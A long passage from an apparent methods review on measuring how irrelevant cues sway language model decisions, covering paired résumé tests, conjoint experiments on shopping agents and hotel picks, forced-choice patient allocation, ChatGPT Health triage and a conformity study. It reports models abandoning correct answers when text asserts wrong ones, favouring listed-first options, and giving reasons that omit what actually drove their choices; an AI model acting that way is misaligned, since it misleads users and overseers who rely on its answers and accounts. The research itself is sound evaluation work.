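The cue is equally strong in every row, but it changes many borderline decisions and very few clear ones. With the same remark and the same model, a study could report an effect of under two points if its applicants were outstanding and 19 points if they were borderline.

Noise should also be greatest near the cut-off, and the results of Bellibatlu and colleagues fit this. Their 16 patients and six types of decision made 96 combinations. All the disagreement between runs came from 21 of these, and the other 75 came out the same way in all ten runs.

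Buecheler and colleagues used the same idea to compare cues that appeared equally strong. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product with an added neutral sentence, and always chose one described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it half the time. They balanced the order of the products throughout. The neutral sentence offset a price increase of 2 percent, while the best-seller claim offset about 13 percent.

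Their results also show that the threshold model is too simple. If each cue had a fixed effect and the noise were always the same, a cue that won more often at equal prices would also offset a larger price increase. But "Only a few left in stock" won 95 percent of the time at equal prices and offset a 1.6 percent price increase, while "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other product, won 72 percent of the time and offset a 22 percent increase. A cue's effect can evidently vary with the product or the price.

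### Heckman's objection

In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman used a threshold model to argue that even a perfectly matched audit of employers could give the wrong answer. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out their argument. Employers care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show, and the audit can mislead if they believe these qualities are equally good on average among white and Black applicants but vary more among white applicants.

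If the fictitious résumés are weak, an applicant needs exceptional hidden qualities to be worth interviewing. More white applicants would have them, so white applicants would get more callbacks. If the résumés are strong, only terrible hidden qualities would rule an applicant out, and more white applicants would have those too, so they would get fewer callbacks. If hidden qualities had a standard deviation of 1 among white applicants and 0.5 among Black applicants, résumés one unit below the cut-off would get callback rates of 16 percent for white applicants and 2 percent for Black applicants. For résumés one unit above the cut-off, the rates would be 84 and 98 percent. The apparent discrimination reverses even though employers apply the same standard to everyone.

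Neumark's solution is to send résumés of varying quality. The more hidden qualities vary within a group, the less a better résumé should raise that group's chance of passing the cut-off, so researchers can estimate the difference in variation from how each group's callbacks respond to quality. This assumes that employers value the same qualifications equally in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but from only 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American-sounding ones. One explanation is that employers saw more hidden variation among Black applicants. At such low callback rates, that would have helped Black applicants, so the measured gap would understate the discrimination. Another is that employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would violate Neumark's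 assumption.

Part of the objection does not apply when a language model sees only the prompt. The résumé has no real applicant behind it, there is no interview, and the same model judges every version. If two versions differ only in the cue, and the model's decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference.

A net effect of 10 points applies to those 200 applications, and a stronger or weaker set could give a different figure. A cue can also change how much the model's answers vary. A remark that made decisions more erratic would produce extra acceptances among weak applicants and extra rejections among strong ones, which could look like two opposite biases. Researchers can detect this by testing cases of different strengths and measuring how much the answers vary in each version.

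The model may also use the cue to guess what the prompt leaves out. It could learn from its training data that some groups vary more than others, then reason as Heckman and Siegelman's employers do. A paired test would correctly measure the effect of the name on the decision, but it could not distinguish this kind of inference from a plain preference for one group.

### 24,024 pairs of résumés

Gao and colleagues carried out one of the largest paired tests of language models in 2026. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each of 14 models saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Since the four pairs for a posting were related,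 the researchers treated each posting as a cluster.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

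Whether Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-3.5 has the larger bias depends on the measure. Llama had the largest gap in percentage points, 3.01 in favour of Black names. But GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of applicants, compared with Llama's 42 percent, so most applicants were probably well above GPT-3.5's cut-off, where a name could rarely change the decision. On the odds scale, GPT-3.5 has the larger bias. The pooled odds ratio in favour of the preferred group is about 1.3 for GPT-3.5 and 1.1 for Llama, and the ratios within pairs are about 2.2 and 1.5.

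GPT-5.4-mini had almost no net gap, at 0.14 percentage points in favour of Black names. Yet it treated the two applicants differently in 7.4 percent of pairs, favouring the white applicant in 871 and the Black applicant in 904. The names may have changed many individual decisions in opposite directions, or some of the differences may be noise, which Bellibatlu and colleagues found even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, treated the answers as deterministic and did not report a baseline from repeated runs. Running the same résumé twice under the same name would help show how many of the differences are noise.

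## How does a conjoint experiment compare many cues at once?

A paired test might show that a neighbour's remark raises the share of applicants a model would interview by 10 percentage points, but it would not show whether two more years of experience would raise it by 5 points or by 50. A conjoint experiment measures both effects in the same set of decisions.

Each feature the experimenter varies is an attribute, and the values it can take are its levels. Experience, for example, could have the levels "two years" and "ten years". A profile is one complete option, such as an applicant or a hotel, with one level for every attribute. A social cue is another attribute, with levels such as "no remark", "my neighbour says yes" and "my neighbour says no". The model either judges one profile at a time, by accepting, rejecting or rating it, or chooses between several profiles in the same prompt.

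### An average over a mix of profiles

Suppose a model accepts or rejects job applications one at a time. The evidence that the applicant can do the job is either strong or weak, and some applications also come with an endorsement. The model accepts the following shares:

| Evidence | Without endorsement | With endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| Weak | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

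The marginal mean of a level is the average outcome for all profiles with that level, whatever their other attributes. If half of the applications have strong evidence, the marginal mean is 57.5 percent with an endorsement and 42.5 percent without one. The endorsement's AMCE is the difference between them, 15 percentage points.

If nine in ten applications have strong evidence, the marginal means are 71.5 and 60.5 percent, and the AMCE is only 11 points. The AMCE has changed only because the mix of applications has changed. The model treats each kind of application as before. Both figures are correct, but an AMCE means little unless the researchers also report the mix of profiles used to calculate it.

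Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give a general formula, which for this example becomes

AMCE = average over a of [ Y(endorsed, a) − Y(not endorsed, a) ]

Here a is one combination of all the other attributes, and Y is the chance that the model accepts a profile with that combination. The average weights each combination by its share of the mix. When the model chooses between profiles, the average also covers the attributes of the competing profiles.

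No experiment has to measure every one of these differences. Because the experimenter assigns endorsements at random, a difference in means is enough:

estimated AMCE = acceptance rate with endorsement − acceptance rate without endorsement

A linear regression with an indicator for each level estimates all the AMCEs together. This doesn't require the AI model to decide by adding up separate scores for each attribute.

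Experimenters often make every level equally likely, which is simple but seldom matches real life. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that researchers can average over a different mix afterwards if the experiment included all the combinations in that mix. A company that ran the example experiment with half of the applications strong could weight the two differences by the shares among its own applicants, which might give 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 points.

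In the same data, strong evidence raises acceptance by 45 points without an endorsement and by 35 with one, so its AMCE is 40 points if half of the applications have an endorsement. The endorsement's effect is less than half as large. That comparison also depends on the levels chosen, because a wider gap between "strong" and "weak" evidence would make the endorsement look minor.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses few enough attributes to test every combination. Its five two-level attributes (sex, race, age, citizenship and education) make 32 profiles. Eighteen models rated each profile from 0 to 100, ten times in each of three roles (loan applicant, job candidate and tenant), for 17,280 ratings in all. Each attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) is then the average of 16 differences, one for each combination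 of the other four attributes.

Black applicants scored 0.9 points higher than white applicants for loans, 1.1 higher for jobs and 1.6 higher for housing. A degree added 1.2 to 2.1 points. Chupilkin kept income, credit score and work record fixed within each setting, so the experiment can't be used to compare their effects with the effect of race. The job candidates were also so well qualified that their ratings averaged 95, which left little room for any attribute to raise them.

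### Checking the assumptions on a model

The difference in means equals the AMCE only if the experimenter assigns the attributes at random. Researchers can test this by checking how often each level occurs and whether any two levels occur together more often than expected. Some experiments exclude combinations on purpose. Hainmueller and colleagues did not allow an imaginary immigrant to be a doctor without at least two years of college. Researchers then have to estimate the effect of being a doctor by comparing only profiles with at least that much education.

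The method also assumes that earlier tasks don't affect later ones (no carry-over). People may judge the fifth pair of candidates against the first four, so Hainmueller and colleagues compare answers to the first task with answers to later ones. Giving a language model each task in a separate conversation avoids this problem, but an experiment that puts several tasks into one conversation needs the same check.

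Conjoint experiments assume that the order of the options doesn't matter, and this is the assumption most likely to fail on a model. In a study of patient selection discussed below, GPT-5 picked the patient listed first in 77 percent of pairs. Researchers can randomise the order so that position is unrelated to the other attributes, then estimate its effect as they would for any other attribute. They should also test whether an attribute has the same effect in each position.

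Randomising the order doesn't remove a model's preference for a position, and it can make that preference harder to notice. If a model always picks option A, whichever profile appears there, balancing the order means it chooses each profile half the time and looks indifferent between them. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns of this problem in forced-choice tests, so researchers should report the position effect alongside the other effects.

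An AMCE also depends on the parts of the prompt that the experimenter holds fixed, including the layout. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked a Gemma model to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a faster, more expensive one. Adding five blank lines after the question cut the probability of choosing the cheap flight from 92 to 59 percent, an effect that repeated runs of the original prompt could not have revealed.

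Because model answers are cheap, researchers may keep adding trials until an effect looks significant. Checking ordinary p-values repeatedly produces too many false positives, and a conjoint experiment has many effects to check. Molitor and colleagues developed confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers look at the data. In the settings they tested, stopping as soon as the results were clear often reduced the sample by more than a quarter.

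### Labels, ratings and prices in an online shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to AI agents, which are models that operate software on a user's behalf. Its system, ABxLab, edits web pages before the agent sees them. The agent had two products open in separate browser tabs and was told to put the best one in the shopping cart.

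The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten label sentences, and placed each sentence on the first product, the second or neither. This made 1,500 set-ups, which they ran on 17 models. They then selected and ran new pairs with equal ratings, and ran those pairs again after editing the prices to be equal too. Altogether they ran more than 80,000 trials.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that the agent chose a product. The first three columns of results come from the original pairs.

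| Model | Higher rated | Cheaper | Label | Label, equal ratings | Label, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 21.2 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 | −50.5 |
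| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 | −34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 | −39.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8 | −50.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 | −27.0 |
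| GPT-5 Nano | 36.6 | 28.2 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 | −43.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 20.7 | 38.5 | −15.6 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – | – |

Only four of the ten sentences in the label columns are social cues. Two cite an authority ("leading" experts or the review site Wirecutter), and two cite other customers ("best seller" and a claim of more than 50,000 buyers). The rest cover things like scarcity, free shipping and a ban on returns. The Wirecutter label had the largest effect in every version of the experiment, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller label.

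Not all of these labels are irrelevant. A free second product is a real benefit, and Wirecutter's choice is some evidence of quality, so a model that follows either isn't necessarily making a mistake. The same is true of ratings, which had the largest effect for most models on the original pairs. Cherep and colleagues did not randomise the ratings, so highly rated products may also have been better in other ways. They did check this for price, by making the prices equal. The product that had been cheaper then lost its advantage, so the models had been responding to the price itself.

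For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each between the original pairs. Ratings affected nearly every model more than they affected people. Labels moved people's choices by 9.9 points, and nine of the 17 models moved less than that. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured therefore doesn't hold for labels. The largest label effects, of 50 points or more, come from the versions with equal ratings, which people did not take. With only 30 participants, the human figures are imprecise, and only the label effect was statistically significant.

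GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product it had viewed first almost every time, ignoring ratings and prices as well as the label. Without the position effect, its label effect of zero could be mistaken for good judgment.

Six of the models also chose for users with stated preferences. A note that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the labels, while a note that the user highly valued such recommendations made the models follow the labels nearly every time. The label effects in the table therefore apply to a user who has expressed no view on expert recommendations.

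### Five hotels and a place in the list

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran a fuller conjoint experiment, in which all seven hotel attributes and the order of the hotels varied at random. Twelve models each saw 3,024 sets of five imaginary hotels and recommended one from each set. The researchers used three types of traveller and nine wordings of the request, and fixed their hypotheses before collecting the data.

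| Change | Effect on chance of recommendation | Equivalent price change per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Price $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | – |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| First in the list instead of a later place | +2.9 points | $12 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points | −$7 |
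| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | $6 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points | $0.50 |

A model choosing at random would recommend each hotel 20 percent of the time, so an effect of 30 points is very large. Since the three ratings were equally common, the AMCEs imply marginal means of about 6 percent for hotels rated 3.9, 16 percent for those rated 4.3 and 38 percent for those rated 4.7. Unlike AMCEs, marginal means don't depend on which level the researchers chose as the baseline.

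Baig and colleagues converted effects to dollars by dividing them by the effect of price. A hotel lost 30 points when its price rose by $120, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so the 2.9 points for being listed first are worth about $12. This conversion assumes that every dollar has the same effect, but hotels lost 21 points over the first $60 of the increase and only 9 over the second $60. Being listed first would be worth about $8 at the lower prices and about $20 at the higher ones.

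The $12 figure also describes individual models poorly. Position had almost no effect on most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Because each model has equal weight, Gemini accounts for roughly three-quarters of the average effect. The effect of eco-certification also varied across models, from 0.2 to 29.9 points.

The average effect of eco-certification also depends on the mix of travellers. The certificate was worth $65 to a couple who said sustainability mattered to them and $37 to a family on a budget. Such couples made a third of the requests, and the average would have been lower if they had made a smaller share.

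Each model also gave a reason for its choice, and the researchers compared how often the reasons mentioned each attribute with how much that attribute affected choices. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But asking a model what influenced it can't replace an experiment, because the models mentioned list position in at most 0.7 percent of their reasons, although it affected choices more than chain membership or recent reviews did. One model also mentioned the hotel's brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand had little influence on the panel's choices.

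Several checks support the main estimates. Every level occurred almost exactly as often as planned, and the large effects varied little between the nine wordings. One check failed because the hotels' names affected the choices, even though the researchers had meant them to be neutral. They had assigned the names at random, so the names' influence shouldn't bias the other effects.

Many of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini and several small open models, were old by the time the study appeared in June 2026, though it also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Baig (one of the two lead authors) and Ali are affiliated with Fandaqah, a hospitality company that paid for the computing. Hotels have a commercial interest in knowing what makes a model recommend them.

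### Choosing between equally sick patients

In the shop and hotel experiments, the options usually differed in ways that mattered. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) instead asked the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT to choose which of two equally suitable patients should get a scarce resource, such as an early specialist appointment. They told the model that the patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

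The patients differed in age, sex or gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to the institution's leaders, public profile and donations. All combinations make 8,748 profiles. The researchers paired these for each of seven scenarios, which gave 30,618 choices. The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100.

| Patient (compared with) | Chance of selection | Priority score |
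|---|---|---|
| Indigenous (white) | +30.7 points | +16.9 |
| Black (white) | +16.3 points | +12.9 |
| Woman (man) | +6.8 points | +6.1 |
| Aged 90 (aged 60) | −8.9 points | −5.1 |
| Large public following (not publicly known) | −16.1 points | −10.5 |
| Major donor (non-donor) | −18.0 points | −16.3 |
| Friend of a leader (no connection) | −19.4 points | −13.2 |
| High-status job (hourly service work) | −19.5 points | −16.7 |

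Human institutions often treat wealthy and well-connected patients better, but the model favored patients with less wealth and fewer connections. These attributes describe the patient rather than anyone's opinion, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a donor's view of who should be treated.

Some of the attributes may be relevant to the decision. The penalty for a high-status job was largest in a scenario about financial support from a hospital foundation. Patients with equal clinical need can differ in financial need, so there may have been a reason to prefer the lower-paid patient. Someone who believes in giving priority to disadvantaged groups might also defend some of the other preferences.

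The order of the patients also had a large effect. In 13 of the 17 comparisons, the size of an attribute's effect depended on whether Patient A or Patient B had it, so Gandhi and Balas estimated the effects separately for each position and averaged them.

The reported odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. The odds ratio for Indigenous patients was 16.5, which would raise a 50 percent chance of being chosen to 94 percent. The actual change averaged 31 percentage points, because the model already favored Patient A so strongly that the attribute often made no difference.

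### Why forced choices make small preferences look large

Suppose an irrelevant attribute leads a model to rate one patient 81 out of 100 and an otherwise identical patient 80. The effect is one point if the model rates patients separately, but there is no effect if it accepts everyone above 60, since both patients qualify.

Suppose the model has to choose between them. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of one point, the model picks the higher-rated patient 84 percent of the time, 34 percentage points above chance. With a standard deviation of half a point, it picks that patient 98 percent of the time, and with no noise, every time. A forced choice therefore measures how large a preference is relative to the noise, so a tiny but consistent preference can look very strong.

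The shopping results fit this explanation. When Cherep and colleagues made the prices equal in pairs that already had equal ratings, the effect of the labels grew in 16 of the 17 models. For GPT-5, it rose from 22 to 53 points. The products and labels stayed the same, but the models could no longer choose by price.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show more bias when they compare people than when they judge them separately. It adapted existing bias tests so that the model either judged one person ("Should the school hire Mary?") or chose between two, such as Mary and James. On a test of who should receive various advantages, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 percentage points when it had to choose, but by about zero when it judged each person separately. Across most of the tests, models were close to neutral in separate judgments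 and strongly skewed in comparisons. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

The difference between the formats was also much smaller when the models answered without reasoning step by step. Reasoning made their preferences more consistent across rewordings of the prompt. This fits the explanation above, that a small preference determines more choices when there is less noise, but larger preferences could produce the same result.

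Many models decline to choose when allowed to. On the same test of advantages, Llama 3.1 70B answered "Prefer not to answer" 92 percent of the time when that was an option. Its remaining answers still favoured women, but by 33 points instead of 77. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to say that two options were equal or that the answer depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave such answers 48 to 100 percent of the time.

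Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that their design probably exaggerated the effects, because the model could not suggest a lottery or refer the decision to a doctor. But the forced choice may not fully explain the effects, because race also affected the priority scores. Being Black instead of white added 13 points to a patient's score relative to the other patient's, whereas Chupilkin found differences of one to two points on the same 0–100 scale. The models and tasks were different, so the gap can't all be attributed to the format. However, GPT-5 scored the two patients side by side and chose one of them in the same answer, so it may have adjusted the scores to match its choice.

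Marcuzzi and colleagues say comparisons can expose biases that separate judgments hide, and recommend them to researchers as a stress test. This is compatible with the view that forced choices exaggerate bias, because a comparison can reveal a real preference that is too small to matter in most decisions. The more useful format depends on how people will use the model. Forced-choice percentages would be of little use to a hospital whose model rates patients one at a time, but a hospital whose model picks between two patients for the last available place should take them seriously, at least when the patients' medical needs are nearly equal.

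## Do remarks by bystanders and peers change model decisions?

The most widely reported evidence that a bystander's remark can change a model's decision comes from the ChatGPT Health experiment, the source of the swollen-calf example. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They wrote each scenario in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results, making 60 base cases. They tested 16 versions of each case and collected 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026.

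Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was, using the same scale as the model: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department now (D). They assigned one correct answer to each of the 30 clear cases and accepted two neighbouring answers for each of the 30 borderline cases. For 24 of the borderline cases, the acceptable answers were C and D.

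In the borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted a "shift" whenever the model's answer differed from the one it gave for a white male patient with no remark and no obstacle to care. Answers shifted in 32 of 240 cases with a remark (13.3 percent), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3 percent). This was the only significant effect in the eight planned tests, which covered the four factors in clear and borderline cases. The researchers call the remark an "anchoring statement", although their example contains no number on which the model could anchor.

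### Two odds ratios for one remark

The pooled odds ratio follows directly from these counts:

odds of a shift without a remark = 8 / 232 = 0.034

odds of a shift with a remark = 32 / 208 = 0.154

pooled odds ratio = 0.154 / 0.034 ≈ 4.5

Ramaswamy and colleagues instead report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This ratio comes from a mixed model, so it describes the effect within a case. It is much higher than the pooled ratio because some cases shifted far more easily than others.

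Suppose all 40 shifts came from six of the 30 borderline cases. Those six cases would supply 48 answers without a remark, of which 8 shifted, and 48 with one, of which 32 shifted. The odds of a shift would be 8/40 = 0.2 without a remark and 32/16 = 2 with one, so the odds ratio within those cases would be 10. Including the other 24 cases adds 192 unshifted answers to each condition, which lowers the ratio to 4.5. In the mixed model, cases vary smoothly instead of falling into two groups, but its estimate is high for the same reason.

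The shift rate quadrupled with a remark, an increase of 10 percentage points, and 87 percent of answers with a remark still matched the reference. Neither odds ratio means that the remark made a shift 11.7 times as likely. The supplement shows that Ramaswamy and colleagues let the baseline odds of a shift differ between cases in their mixed model but assumed that the remark multiplied those odds equally in every case. If the remark affected some cases much more than others, even that wide confidence interval may be too narrow.

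The 240 answers without a remark consist of eight for each borderline case, and one of those eight is the reference answer, which cannot differ from itself. Excluding these 30 reference answers changes the results only slightly, giving a shift rate of 3.8 percent without a remark and a pooled odds ratio of 3.9.

The other 210 answers also give a rough idea of how much ChatGPT Health's answers vary by chance. Their cases differed from the reference in the patient's race, sex or obstacle to care, none of which had a significant effect, and fewer than 4 percent of the answers shifted. Chance variation therefore probably doesn't explain the 13.3 percent rate.

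### Reassurance and false alarm

In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the odds ratio of 11.7 to friends and relatives who "minimized symptoms". Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a news summary for clinicians, repeated this, describing a marked shift "toward less urgent care". Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues also wrote in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that the system recommended less urgent care when a family member dismissed the symptoms.

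According to the methods section, however, the remarks included false alarm as well as false reassurance, and the figure of 11.7 covers shifts in either direction. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Those totals include 8 shifts that happened without a remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with a remark were towards less urgent care. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a friend's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health less cautious by a factor close to 11.7.

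An even split could mean that the model followed the friend in both directions, lowering its urgency after reassurance and raising it after alarm. It could also mean that the remark changed borderline answers regardless of what the friend said. Only the first would be deference to a bystander, and telling the two apart requires knowing the net effect.

The published counts don't give that figure. The supplement's list of conditions records only whether a remark was present, and the prompt template has a single slot for it. Neither shows which cases included a reassuring remark and which included an alarming one, or whether the researchers assigned the two kinds at random. Ramaswamy and colleagues have released their prompts and responses, so other researchers could count the cases of each kind.

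Half of the prompts also included a sentence about an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport. This raised the number of shifts only from 17 to 23 out of 240, which was not significant, so an extra sentence alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shifts. But the obstacle came near the end of the prompt and the friend's remark near the beginning. A neutral sentence from the same friend would have been a better comparison.

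Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 were between answers that the physicians considered acceptable. This makes the result less alarming than it first appears, though for most of these patients the two acceptable answers were a trip to hospital now and an appointment in the next day or two.

### Clear cases and the number of real tests

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the correct answer, in the 14 clear cases whose correct answer was C or D. Under-triage occurred in 20 of 112 answers without a remark and 15 of 112 with one. The mixed model estimated that the remark reduced these dangerous errors, but the effect was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.31, confidence interval 0.07 to 1.30).

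When a reviewer asked about the difference between clear and borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a remark can change the answer when two answers are defensible, but is less likely to when the clinical evidence is strong. The threshold model makes the same prediction. The experiment is a weak test of it, however, because the analyses of clear and borderline cases measured different outcomes. A remark that pushed a correct answer to a more urgent level would count as a shift in a borderline case, but not as under-triage in a clear one. The effects of reassuring and alarming remarks could also have cancelled out.

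Another model gave inconsistent answers on clear emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, which mainly disputes the original study's answer format, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran all 16 versions of the released prompts for asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, using the cases without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 versions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied particularly when the remark was present. Two cases are weak evidence, but they count against assuming that remarks have no effect in clear emergencies.

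One of the journal's reviewers questioned whether the study was as large as it appeared, writing that if the variations hardly affect the output, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The borderline result is based on 30 cases from 15 medical scenarios, no matter how many versions of each the researchers ran.

The problem is worse for the finding that attracted the most attention. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported that ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in over half of the cases that needed immediate hospital care. That figure is 33 of 64 responses to four cases covering two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 wrong responses were about asthma. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, all 128 responses were correct.

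### Taking away the speaker

"My friend said it's nothing serious" contains both a speaker and a claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no version that read only "It's nothing serious", so their results can't show whether the claim would have had the same effect without the friend. Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu compared claims with and without a speaker in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026).

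Hu and Qu asked six models 2,500 science, knowledge and reasoning questions twice each. The first prompt contained only the question and its options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option. For the second, they added the model's first answer and six lines asserting a wrong option, the one the model had ranked highest among the wrong ones. They always took the most probable option as the answer, so a random draw could not cause a change.

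The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong on the second reading. When the researchers only asked the model to double-check, the rate was 10.3 percent. Six neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, raised it to 19.7 percent.

Hu and Qu then varied who stated the answer. One version had no speaker and described the lines only as text that had appeared before the final answer, then repeated "The answer is B" six times. Other versions attributed each line to a numbered person, to a named peer who was "fairly sure", or to a member of a panel of expert professors. They also ran versions in which all six lines gave the correct option.

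| Who asserts the answer | Correct answers abandoned, lines wrong | Correct answers abandoned, lines correct | Wrong answers corrected, lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 66.5% | 25.7% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 15.7% | 78.4% |

The first row gives the baseline rate without speakers, 66.5 percent. Labelling the speakers as numbered people lowered the rate by 9 points, to 57.4 percent, and making them chatty named peers restored it. Researchers who tested only the numbered people could easily have attributed the whole 57.4 percent to conformity.

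Part of the floor is disruption rather than persuasion. Models abandoned a quarter of their correct answers even when six lines with no speaker asserted the correct answer, which can hardly have persuaded them to switch. Subtracting the second column from the first isolates the effect of changing which answer the lines assert: 41 points with no speaker, 33 with numbered people, 51 with named peers and 64 with the expert panel. On this measure, just under two-thirds of the panel's effect remains without a speaker, compared with 84 percent on the raw rates. Hu and Qu's conclusion that most of the effect needs no speaker still holds, but named peers now have more influence than an assertion with no speaker.

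A placebo helped rule out the simple explanation that models copy whatever letter appears in the prompt. When the six lines asserted an option that didn't exist, such as E on a question with options A to D, the harmful revision rate was only 15.2 percent. The exact wording mattered little, since six differently phrased assertions produced a rate of 65.9 percent. Asserting a randomly chosen wrong option produced a rate of 60.7 percent, nearly as high as asserting the wrong option the model was most likely to choose.

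In a harder test, two of the models answered in their own words without seeing the options. An assertion with no speaker attached changed 75.4 percent of their correct answers, a higher rate than in the main experiment. A plain request to double-check changed about 49 percent in this format, so the assertion added 26.5 points, roughly half of what it added in the multiple-choice test.

### One voice or several

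If a model treats peers as independent witnesses, six people should persuade it more than one person repeating the same claim. Hu and Qu tested this on two of the models and two of the question sets. One version repeated an identical line with no speaker, and the other attributed each line to a different named person.

| Lines asserting the wrong answer | Different named speakers | Same line repeated, no speaker |
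|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

A single line with no speaker changed more correct answers than remarks from any number of named people. A second speaker added 16 points to the effect of the first, but further speakers added little, and six had less influence than three. Repeating the speakerless line made it less effective, perhaps because the repetition looked like a glitch. Hu and Qu therefore treat the ordering of the two columns as more reliable than the exact trend. The repeated line also lacks a name, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the value of an independent witness.

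These comparisons are relevant to systems where several AI agents vote or where a model reads documents from a search, because three agents that read the same web page may all repeat its error.

### What "no speaker" leaves in place

A model can still have reason to believe a sentence with no speaker, because someone put it in the prompt and it might be a hint or an extract from an answer key. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" only to mean that the prompt names no person, group or status. To test whether the text's apparent source mattered, they placed the wrong answer in a "corrupted log" and found a harmful revision rate of 67.7 percent. In a separate test on two models, describing the assertions as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97 to 52 percent, so the models gave less weight to text that was plainly not evidence, but still far too much.

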